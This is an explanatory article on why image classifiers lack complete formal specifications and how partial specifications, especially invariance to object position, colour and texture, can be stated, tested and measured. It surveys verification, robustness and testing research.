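# Invariance to object position, colour and texture as a requirement on image classifiers that have no formal specification

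## What an image classifier does and what a formal specification would say

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Nearly all current image classifiers are deep neural networks (DNNs), which are functions with very many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. People use image classifiers for serious jobs such as reading medical scans and spotting pedestrians from a moving car.

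Engineers can in principle specify the correct output for every input to a conventional program, but nobody can do this in full for an image classifier. They can still state one part of the requirement exactly. The label should stay the same when the object in a picture changes position, colour or surface texture but remains the same kind of object. A classifier that meets this requirement is invariant to those changes.

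### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) gives the array's size as c × w × h, where c is the number of colour channels (normally three, for red, green and blue) and w and h are the width and height in pixels. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses in its classification tests. A colour image of that size has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The array does not mark which pixels show a dog and which show the grass behind it.

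The classifier is a function f that turns this array into a list of scores, one for each label. In most networks, a last step called softmax rescales the scores so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1. The program's answer is the label with the highest score. If "dog" scores 0.90 on one picture and 0.51 on another, and "cat" gets the rest, the answer is "dog" both times. Kästner (2025) warns in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* that most models are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the answer is right nine times in ten.

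Training sets the adjustable numbers. The computer runs a labelled image through the function, compares the scores with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the right label would score higher next time. It repeats this for every image in the collection, and usually goes through the whole collection many times.

The most important collection for this subject is ImageNet, particularly the 1,000-class version its makers fixed for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size from 2012 on as 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking and tuning during development) and 100,000 for testing. The makers gathered candidate pictures by typing class names into image search engines, then paid workers on an online marketplace to vote on whether each picture contained the object. The classes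 are often narrow. For example, ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds but no general "dog" class.

Several kinds of network classify images. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so it checks for the same patterns at every position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

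Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. The best-known, CLIP, was trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). To classify a picture, such a model turns the picture and each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into vectors (long lists of numbers), then picks the name whose vector best matches the picture's. It needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

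Multimodal language models, the kind behind current chatbots, join an image-reading network to a language model and answer in free text. Someone then has to map that text to a name on the list. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, the full list of names and 31,250 ImageNet pictures. It scored 43% when its answer had to match a listed name exactly, and 53% when they replaced each answer that wasn't on the list with the closest name that was. The mapping affects which label comes out, so it is part of the classifier. The internal design makes no difference to a requirement on inputs and outputs, since all of these programs take in an array and return a label.

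### Test accuracy and the source of the pictures

A network with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training images, so developers hold some labelled images back and measure accuracy, the share of those images that the network labels correctly. Most papers still report this figure. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set and compared current models on it. With the corrected labels, the transformer EVA-02 reached 91.4%, the convolutional network EfficientNet-L2 90.5%, the largest vision-language model in the comparison (a version of SigLIP 2) 89.0%, and OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-5.4 77.6%.

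The relabelling also showed that the original labels are an imprecise standard for judging classifiers. About 12% of them were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 of their test images and found five errors. Part of the gap is probably because the two teams asked different questions. The original workers confirmed or rejected a single proposed label, while Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators to look for every listed class that stands out in the picture and to distinguish look-alikes. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a layman. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

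GPT-5.4 gained five percentage points from the corrected labels and EVA-02 gained almost nothing. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on labelled training data are more sensitive to label quality. Another way to interpret this is that a network trained on ImageNet learns the labellers' habits as well as the look of the objects, and both raise its measured accuracy.

That is one case of a wider limit on test accuracy. The training images and the held-out images come from the same source, so the accuracy figure describes only pictures from that source. Relying on it in use means assuming that the pictures there come from the same source too, which Kästner calls an often unstated assumption. The assumption regularly fails. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for DNNs, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) mention changes in the weather, new camera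 set-ups in cars, and differences in imaging procedure between medical datasets. Accuracy mostly drops in such cases. Using one source for both sets can also hide what the classifier responds to. If nearly every dog in the collection stands on grass, nearly every dog in the test images does too, and a classifier that responds to the grass can score about as well as one that responds to the dog.

### What a full specification looks like

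Most of engineering has a better standard than average success on a sample, which is the formal specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines this as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". The usual classroom example is sorting a list of numbers, and the contrast with images depends on the details of that example.

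The specification has two parts. A precondition says what must be true of the input before the program runs, and a postcondition says what must be true of the output afterwards. In *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of program proofs, the precondition for sorting is hardly more than that the array has at least one element, and that any two elements can be compared. The postcondition has two clauses:

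- The output is in order: for every position i except the last, a[i] ≤ a[i+1].
- The output is a permutation of the input: every value occurs in it exactly as many times as it did before.

For the input 3, 1, 2, 3, the output 1, 2, 3, 3 satisfies both clauses. The output 1, 2, 3 is in order but fails the second clause because it is missing a 3. Both clauses are needed, because the ordering clause alone would allow a program that always returned four zeros, and the permutation clause alone would allow one that returned its input unchanged, even if it was out of order. Together, they allow exactly one output for any list of numbers.

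A machine can check this by comparing the n − 1 pairs of neighbours in an output list of n numbers and counting how often each value occurs in the input and in the output. The check doesn't depend on how the program sorts, so the same two clauses are used for quite different methods. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) states them for Quicksort, *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) for the much slower bubble sort, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) for a variant of patience sort. The 2026 paper goes beyond checking individual outputs to a theorem that covers every list of natural numbers, using Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

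A specification also sets a strict standard. Kästner uses the example of a function that returns the next day's date. If it gets one valid date wrong, it has a bug. Nobody would call it 99% accurate and ship it, whereas a classifier that is right on 90% of its test images may be good.

### The same exercise for "dog" and "cat"

A specification for a program that must output "dog" or "cat" might have the precondition that the input is an array of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255, and that it shows one animal, either a dog or a cat. The postcondition would be that the output is "dog" if the array shows a dog and "cat" if it shows a cat.

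This has the same form as the sorting specification, but a computer cannot evaluate it. "In order" meant a comparison between numbers, which a computer can carry out. Nobody has managed to define "shows a dog" in terms of the 150,528 numbers. Without that definition, the postcondition only requires the program to answer "dog" when "dog" is the right answer. The precondition has the same problem, because a checker would already have to recognise animals to tell whether the picture contains one.

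Dunn and colleagues write O(x) for the correct label of image x and say that a test fails if the classifier's label differs from O(x). This definition is exact, but O only names the missing specification, and they add that if anyone had direct access to O, there would be no need to train a network. Software testers call the lack of a source of correct answers the test oracle problem. Seshia and colleagues ask of a car's module that tells humans from other objects, "What is the specification for such a module?", and list the question among the open challenges. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

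The labelled images are a partial specification, as Kästner allows, in the sense that each pairs an input with a required output. They specify labels only for those images, and some of the labels are wrong. Kästner also considers treating the trained network itself as the specification. This would be precise, but every answer the network gives would then be correct by definition, including "cat" for a picture of a dog.

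### A brown dog on grass

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog with a smooth coat, left of centre. We could change the dog's position by moving it to the right-hand edge of the frame, its colour by making the coat black, or its texture by making the coat curly. After each of these changes alone, the picture still shows a dog.

These changes are large when measured in pixels. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object in an average ImageNet class fills 35.8% of the picture. A dog of that size takes up roughly 54,000 of the 150,528 numbers in the image. Moving it changes most of those numbers, along with the numbers for the grass it now covers. Dunn and colleagues call position, colour and texture higher-level features because they belong to the object in the scene, not to any single pixel.

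Here a rule can require the classifier to give the edited picture the same label as the original, without defining "dog". A machine can check this by comparing the two outputs. Whoever makes the edit must still be sure that the result is a dog, but that is much easier than defining one. Kästner calls rules of this type partial specifications. A wrong program can satisfy them, as it could satisfy each sorting clause on its own. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every picture passes because its label never changes.

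Whether the rule is worth having depends on three questions. The first is why the full specification is missing, and whether more effort could supply it or the obstacle lies in the task itself. The second is which invariances should hold. A dog with a black coat is still a dog, but when the labels are 120 breeds, coat colour may help distinguish one breed from another. The third is what a violation shows. If the label changes from "dog" to "cat" when the dog moves to the edge of the frame, the classifier has certainly got one of the two pictures wrong, but it is much less clear what we can infer about its performance on the pictures it will meet in use.

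## Why image classifiers have no complete formal specification

The argument that image classifiers lack a complete specification has four steps:

1. Human judgement fixes the right label for a picture.
2. Nobody knows a formula over pixel values that reproduces that judgement.
3. If somebody did, there would be no need to train a network.
4. A tester therefore has no independent source of right answers for pictures outside the labelled collection. This is the test oracle problem.

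Much of the work on this question comes from engineers who want to put classifiers in cars, so the usual example is a program that recognises pedestrians.

### Who decides the right label

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) use f for a function that models how people label images, but don't define it further. They treat a trained network as an approximation of f built from a finite number of examples. They say image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense" because the ideal is to match human perception. The traditional measure of correctness, the probability of a wrong label on images drawn from some distribution, doesn't provide a specification either, since a label is wrong only if it differs from f.

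This step needs a correction, because people sometimes defer to facts that the picture doesn't show, as Volkov and colleagues did with ImageNet's mislabelled snake. A radiologist may likewise revise a reading of a scan after a biopsy. This makes the problem harder, because if two species can produce the same pixels, no formula over pixels can tell them apart. Many ImageNet pictures also have more than one valid label, so a specification would have to allow several answers for them or include a rule for choosing the main object.

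### Definitions that need defining

The obvious way to write the missing formula is to describe an object by its parts. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try this for pedestrians while assessing ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Their condition is roughly that the image I contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected. In first-order logic, a formal language built from "and", "not" and "there exists", it becomes:

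Ped(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

A computer can't evaluate this formula. Leg(l) is true if some group of pixels shows a leg, and nobody has a formula for that either. The formula defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Defining a leg by its thigh, knee and shin wouldn't solve it, because those parts would need formulas too.

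Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, find the same regress in dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer might therefore write "person" instead, but looking up "person" leads to "human", and so on without end. They acknowledge that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters more for an image classifier, which receives only an array of numbers, than for a payroll program, which can leave "employee" undefined because somebody gives it a list of employees.

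The formula would be incomplete even if "leg" and "head" were available. It is a sufficient condition, so anything that satisfies it is very likely a pedestrian, but some pedestrians don't satisfy it, such as someone in a wheelchair with one arm and a hidden head. Salay and Czarnecki also offer a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but so are many other things. The two conditions leave undecided a large set of objects that are under eight feet tall but don't satisfy the formula.

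*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests that functions such as image classification may be "inherently unspecifiable", an idea it takes from Spanfelner and colleagues. It cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories, which also depend on examples. If so, adding more rules won't complete the specification, and this kind of task may require learning from examples.

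Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a specification language closer to images than logic is could partly solve the grounding problem. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, a flexible template of connected parts. An engineer can read the template, and a computer can check whether it fits an array of pixels. However, developers still train part of the template on examples, so a term that logic left undefined, such as "leg", is learned rather than specified.

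### Whether a formula would make training unnecessary

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use stop signs to argue for the third step. A formula that captured the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels could serve as the basis for a detector, and nobody would then need machine learning. Dunn and colleagues make the same point about their correct label O(x).

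A complete specification of image classification that a machine could check would already be a classifier. If a computer could evaluate the postcondition "this picture shows an L", it could try all 1,000 ImageNet labels in turn and return the one that passed. The main reason left for training a network would be speed. This argument depends on the short list of possible outputs, so it does not apply to software in general. The specification for sorting is easy to check but doesn't provide a method for sorting, and a program that tried every ordering of 20 numbers until one passed could need more than two quintillion attempts.

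Salay and Czarnecki conclude from this that developers should use conventional programming, not machine learning, for any safety requirement they can specify completely. They can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they can for "detect obstacles within 10 meters", since radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can do it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement may be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting people.

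Seshia and colleagues similarly think that specifying the learned component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, without mentioning labels. This is good advice for such properties, but the specification needs labels when the right action depends on what the object is. A car has to brake for a stop sign but not for a billboard. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles has to identify which of them is a pedestrian.

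### What the tester is missing

A person can serve as the test oracle for any one picture by looking at it, but there are too many pictures to check this way. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), a report from a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes how modern testing tools force a program through millions or billions of behaviours without a developer's help. Nobody can check that many outputs by hand, so the tools rely on properties that a machine can check. At five seconds a picture, one person would need about 1,400 hours to check a million pictures. The relabelling of ImageNet also suggests that the person's answers would depend partly on their instructions.

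Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 can still be used without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Even assuming that engineers could read the program's inner workings, only 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable program, the figures were 26% and 97%. Neural networks are hard to read, so verifying them would be difficult even with a specification, but nearly all of the standard's testing methods would become usable.

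### The labelled images as the specification

The labelled images could be considered a specification. Delseny and colleagues partly agree, arguing that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification and that it is sometimes the only way to state what the system should do. The dataset must then meet the standards for any specification, such as correctness and completeness, and also represent the conditions of use.

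The demand for a representative sample is very hard to meet. Nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, as it is for photographs of open streets. Delseny and colleagues think that some tasks are more manageable, and give the example of a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms. These images all show the same part of the body, are taken under a strict procedure, and vary mainly with traits such as age and body size that a careful sampler can balance. For images in general, they conclude that engineers can detect some unrepresentative samples but can't guarantee a representative one.

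Salay and Czarnecki's more basic objection is that a training set covers only its own members, while a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs.

Held-out test images are a fairer standard, but many different classifiers can meet it equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. Their test accuracies were nearly identical, averaging about 76% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

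The team then ran stress tests, which use pictures that differ from the training data in a chosen way. On pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its earlier value. The seed made much less difference on some other stress tests. The team found similar differences among networks that grade eye disease from retinal photographs when it tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

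The team calls this underspecification because the training data and the test score together don't determine which classifier training produces. If the labelled images are the specification, all 50 copies satisfy it about equally well, and how each one handles pixelated pictures depends on chance. The argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of ResNet-50, which is far behind today's best classifiers. Developers could add pixelated pictures to the dataset, but the same problem would remain for any kind of change the dataset still leaves out.

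A common way to extend a specification beyond the labelled dataset is to require the same label for every image within a small pixel distance of a labelled one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The largest distance used in a 2021 competition for verification tools allowed each pixel to change by 0.05, but any two images of the same digit differed by clearly more than that in at least one pixel. As a result, the neighbourhoods of the training images contained infinitely many arrays but covered 0% of the test images.

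### Simulators and second networks

If nobody can get from pixels to the right label, a tester can start from the label and produce the pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose doing this with the simulators that car makers already use. The tester chooses settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, the road and the weather. The simulator g turns them into an image g(s), and the network f gives its answer f(g(s)). The requirement has the form:

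for every setting s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds

Here Φ could be the property that f reports a pedestrian whenever s includes one. The tester knows the right answer, having put the pedestrian there. Girard-Satabin and colleagues verified a toy version of a self-driving car's perception system this way. Such a proof covers every picture the simulator could generate.

A specification based on a simulator covers only the pictures that the simulator can produce. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A simulator that couldn't produce that combination would not have exposed the fault. The specification also depends on human judgement, because someone must decide whether the simulated pedestrians look enough like real ones.

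Xie and colleagues use a second network as a substitute for the missing specification. They train this "specification network" g for one narrow task, such as recognising stop signs, and then require that if g(x) = "yes", the main network gives f(x) = "decelerate". Since both networks are mathematical functions, a verification tool can try to prove that the rule holds for all inputs or find an input that breaks it.

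Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 such checks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using very small networks and shrinking the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. One of the rules required f to output a class whenever g detected it. The tool proved this rule for all the traffic-sign networks, but for the digits it found a counterexample in every check that finished. They suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had such low resolution.

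A proof of this kind shows that f agrees with g, but g has no specification either. If g misses a stop sign, the rule requires nothing of f. If the two networks disagree, a person has to look at the picture to see which is wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. This would make shared mistakes less likely but not impossible.

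A large multimodal model is the obvious candidate for g today, but it would be a poor choice for ImageNet's narrow classes. GPT-5.4 was less accurate than EVA-02 on them and would make more mistakes than the classifier it was checking. A multimodal model might do much better on a coarse question, such as whether an image shows a dog or a cat.

### Neuron patterns and clear cases

Geng and colleagues look for the specification inside the trained network. They call a neuron active on an input if its output is positive. For the digit 1, they listed the neurons active on at least 99% of the training images of a 1, and those inactive on at least 99% of them. An input follows the pattern if it activates every neuron on the first list and none on the second. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) followed the pattern, and no test image of another digit did. A verification tool then proved that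 the network gives the label 1 to every possible input that follows the pattern.

That is a big improvement on 0%, and Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST". But it sets no requirement for the other 16% of test images. A looser pattern, based on all of the training images, covered 1,124 of the 1,135 test images but also matched eight images of other digits.

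The larger weakness is that the pattern is a list of neurons in one particular network, so a newly trained network would need a new list. The proof connects the network's inner state to its own output, and the only link to what people see is the sample of labelled images. An array of random noise that happened to follow the pattern would count as a 1. Kästner's objection to treating a network as its own specification largely applies here too.

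A more recent proposal, *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026), describes classifications without referring to the inside of the network. It uses topology, a branch of mathematics that can express nearness without measuring distances. Each picture is a point, and a person marks the set of pictures that are clear cases of each label. Pichler and Tagliaferri then build the smallest collection of regions that includes these marked sets and meets the usual rules of topology. A label is robust at a picture if one of these regions contains the picture and includes only pictures with that label. They also define a new kind of "if–then", in which label A robustly implies label B when A has at least one robust case and every robust case of A is also a case of B.

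Their example has eight handwritten digits, five 8s and three 7s. The three 8s that a person marked as clear each have two clear circles, but the other two 8s don't. "Every 8 has two circles" is therefore false, but "8 robustly implies two circles" is true. This improves on the pedestrian formula because the logic can express a rule that holds for clear cases and tolerates borderline ones.

But a person supplied everything the logic works on: the labels, the clear cases and the judgement about circles. Pichler and Tagliaferri acknowledge this. They prove that a smallest collection of regions always exists, and present it as a way to avoid adding robustness beyond what the person's choices require. For new pictures, they suggest training a classifier on extra labels such as "robust 8", so a network would again be estimating something that nobody has defined.

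### Three claims that people run together

As Salay and Czarnecki define it, a complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, meaning each input that satisfies the precondition. A partial specification allows at least one output for each legal input and may allow several. These definitions help to separate three easily confused claims: that nobody has written a complete specification, that none can exist, and that no specification of any kind is possible.

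There is good evidence that nobody has written a complete specification for recognising everyday objects in photographs. Each attempt above either covers only some pictures or relies on a person or a trained network for the labels.

If every possible image of a fixed size had a single right label, a table listing each image with its label would be a complete formal specification, and it would exist in the mathematical sense. The table would be finite, but nobody could ever fill it in, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each, can take 256^150,528 forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. A trained network is also a formula over pixels that someone has written down, and its only defect as a specification is that it is sometimes wrong. Nobody has a formula that is right and that people could know to be right without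 looking at the pictures one by one.

The evidence about human categories gives good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short formula of this kind, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The claim tends to become stronger as it is cited. Seshia and colleagues wrote that specifying such components is hard and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test. Xie and colleagues cite the same work as arguing that it is impossible.

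Partial specifications are possible for image classifiers. The eight-foot limit on pedestrians' height is one, at least for a system that can measure height. Another is the rule that a pedestrian remains a pedestrian when it moves to another part of the image, which Salay and Czarnecki give as a common requirement. Devanbu and colleagues say that the label "inherently unspecifiable" is "surely true" of complete specifications, but they recommend that research concentrate on partial ones.

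### The case for partial specifications

Devanbu and colleagues base their case on how engineers treat ordinary software. Writing a full specification takes a lot of work there too, so engineers commonly verify necessary conditions, which every correct program must meet. For example, a program must never follow a null pointer, which is a reference to a memory location that doesn't exist. A program that meets this condition can still compute the wrong payroll, but any program that breaks it is faulty, whatever its purpose. Engineers can therefore write the check once and run it on every program. Devanbu and colleagues call for equivalent conditions for neural networks, as well as more conditions tied to particular tasks, such as a maximum steering angle for a network that steers a car.

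Necessary conditions like these also ease the oracle problem, because a testing tool that generates a million inputs can check each output against them even when nobody knows the right output. Salay and Czarnecki add that developers can use a partial specification to choose training images, guide training, and monitor the network in operation, where a violation can trigger a safe response.

Invariances are especially worth writing down when the full specification is missing, because each one can rule out faulty classifiers that meet the other conditions. A complete specification would already imply which changes leave the label unchanged, so stating them separately would add nothing. Setting the limits of a permitted change still takes human judgement, which researchers can measure in experiments. Engineers can also write a requirement in ordinary language and test it on generated images.

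Devanbu and colleagues show how easily even a partial specification can be wrong. One example is the rule that changing every pixel value by at most some small amount ε must never change the label. A picture of a dog can be turned into a picture of a cat in steps no larger than ε. Since the label must stay the same at every step, the cat must be labelled "dog". The same reasoning connects any two images, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy the rule. In practice, verifiers avoid this problem by applying the rule only near a small sample of images. A rule about the depicted object also avoids it, because such a rule applies only while the picture still shows that object.

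## What it means for a classifier to be invariant to a feature

A rule about the depicted object has to state exactly which edits it covers. Dunn and colleagues do this with two functions. A perturbation function t takes an image x and a parameter p and returns an edited image t(x, p). For a shift, p is a pair of numbers, such as 30 pixels right and 0 pixels down. A similarity constraint d returns true only for safe values of p, meaning those that leave the right label O unchanged:

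if d(p) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x) for every image x

If f(x) is the label that the classifier returns, the requirement is:

if d(p) is true, then f(t(x, p)) = O(x)

Suppose a tester shifts a photograph labelled "dog" by a safe amount and the classifier answers "cat". Dunn and colleagues prove in one step that this is a failing test. The constraint on safe shifts guarantees that the right label is still "dog". One human label therefore supports as many tests as there are safe shifts. If shifts of up to 30 pixels in each direction are safe, the tester can use 61 × 61 = 3,721 versions of one photograph.

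Choosing d now requires human judgement. The condition on d is strict because d depends only on p and has to work for every image. Shifting an image 100 pixels to the right keeps a dog at the left edge in the frame, but pushes a dog at the right edge out of it. A tester who knows where the dog is could let d depend on x as well, and so permit larger shifts for some images. The definition of t must also specify how to fill the empty strip that a shift leaves along one side of the image.

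### The same label or the right label

*SeFaR* (2026), a paper on testing DNNs by changing meaningful features, gives a definition that doesn't mention the correct label and requires only that f(t(x, p)) = f(x), in the notation above. This is invariance in the strict sense. A tester can check it on unlabelled photographs, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. But a classifier that gives every picture the same label also meets this definition, even though it is useless.

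The two requirements agree on any image that the classifier labels correctly before the edit, but conflict on an image that it labels wrongly. A classifier that calls a dog "cat" both before and after a shift is invariant but fails Dunn and colleagues' test, while one that switches from "cat" to "dog" passes the test but isn't invariant. *SeFaR* deals with the problem by adding a condition on the output: whenever the input satisfies a precondition, the output must satisfy a postcondition, both before and after the change.

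### Invariance and equivariance

An object detector labels an object, such as a dog, and draws a box around it. If the dog moves 50 pixels to the right, the box should move with it. This property is called equivariance, which means that a change to the input produces a matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as the detector's label should when the dog moves.

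The distinction affects how useful a proof about a classifier is for other tasks. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, but the method in *Certified geometric robustness* so far covers only classifiers. They name object detection, which has its own constraints, as the next step.

The convolutional layers in a classifier are also equivariant to shifts. Each layer applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output by the same amount, except near the edges. A network built from these layers becomes invariant only if a later step discards the position, for example by averaging the output over the whole picture.

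### Distance in pixels

Most research on robustness uses pixel perturbations, which fit the same form. The edit adds an array of numbers to the image, so t(x, p) = x + p, and d(p) is true if p is small enough. One common measure of size is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This requirement is very different from invariance to position.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels shows a white square, 50 pixels on each side, on a black background, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Moving the square 50 pixels to the right turns 2,500 white pixels black and 2,500 black pixels white. Each pixel has three colour values, so 15,000 numbers change by 1, and the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √15,000, or about 122. A common bound on this distance for pictures of this size is 3. Spread evenly, a distance of 3 changes each number by less than 0.008, which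 is about two of the 256 possible levels.

Even a move of one pixel gives a distance that exceeds the bound. It changes a column of 50 pixels on each side of the square, so the distance is √300, or about 17. The distance stops growing once the square has moved by its own width, so it is 122 for moves of both 50 and 150 pixels. Changes in brightness are also large by this measure. Adding 0.4 to every number in a picture dark enough to allow it gives a distance of about 155.

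Edits that do change the correct label can be much smaller. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at a distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22. A bound loose enough to allow the moved square would therefore also allow the goldfinch-to-pineapple swap.

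A better measure of distance would have to place any two images with the same label closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone with the measure and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

### Too much invariance

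A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when the right label changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. For each ImageNet picture, the network produces 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that it doesn't use for the label, which together with the scores determine the picture exactly.

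The team took the scores from one picture and the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks such as ResNet-18 (30.4%). The team also got nearly the same result with ResNet-152, which can't run backwards, by adjusting the pixels of an image until its scores matched another's.

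Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the usual training objective. It rewards a network for finding features that predict the label, but once a few features do that well, it does little to make the network use the rest. This is plausible, though the images in the experiment were artificial and the team did not limit the size of the edit. Without a limit, any wrong answer can count as excessive invariance. For example, if a classifier mistakes a certain 3 for an 8, changing a correctly classified 8 into that 3 leaves its answer the same.

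Tramèr and colleagues therefore limited the size of their edits to handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they found the most similar training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the edited digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 88% of the hand-edited digits.

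The team gave these hand-edited digits to a classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its labels matched the people's only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the similarity constraint is wrong, because a change of 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another. The classifier kept the old label, as the proof guaranteed, even though the edit had changed the digit.

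Training for robustness to pixel perturbations made this problem worse. With a bound of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the edited digits that people had relabelled, while a network adversarially trained for that bound (on images perturbed to cause errors) agreed on none. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

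Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only dataset on which anyone could train strongly robust networks. The argument should also apply to photographs with small objects, since a small edit can cover such an object completely. A test of invariance can't detect this defect, because every edit in the test preserves the correct label. The tester also needs edits that change the correct label in a known way, such as replacing a dog with a cat.

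### Measuring invariance on a set of images

Suppose a tester shifts 1,000 labelled images by a safe amount and compares the classifier's answers before and after.

| Before the shift | After the shift | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same label | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different label | 20 |

The classifier labels 740 of 1,000 images (74%) correctly both before and after the shift. It labels another 60 correctly only before the shift and 40 only after it, so its accuracy is 80% before and 78% after. It gives a further 140 images the same wrong label both times, so its consistency, the share of images whose label stays the same, is 88%.

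The two-point fall in accuracy makes the classifier look more stable than it is, because the 40 gains cancel out most of the 60 losses. In total, 120 images changed label, which a reader couldn't calculate from the two accuracy figures alone. With accuracy of 80% before and 78% after, the share of images classified correctly both times could be anywhere from 58% to 78%, and consistency could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

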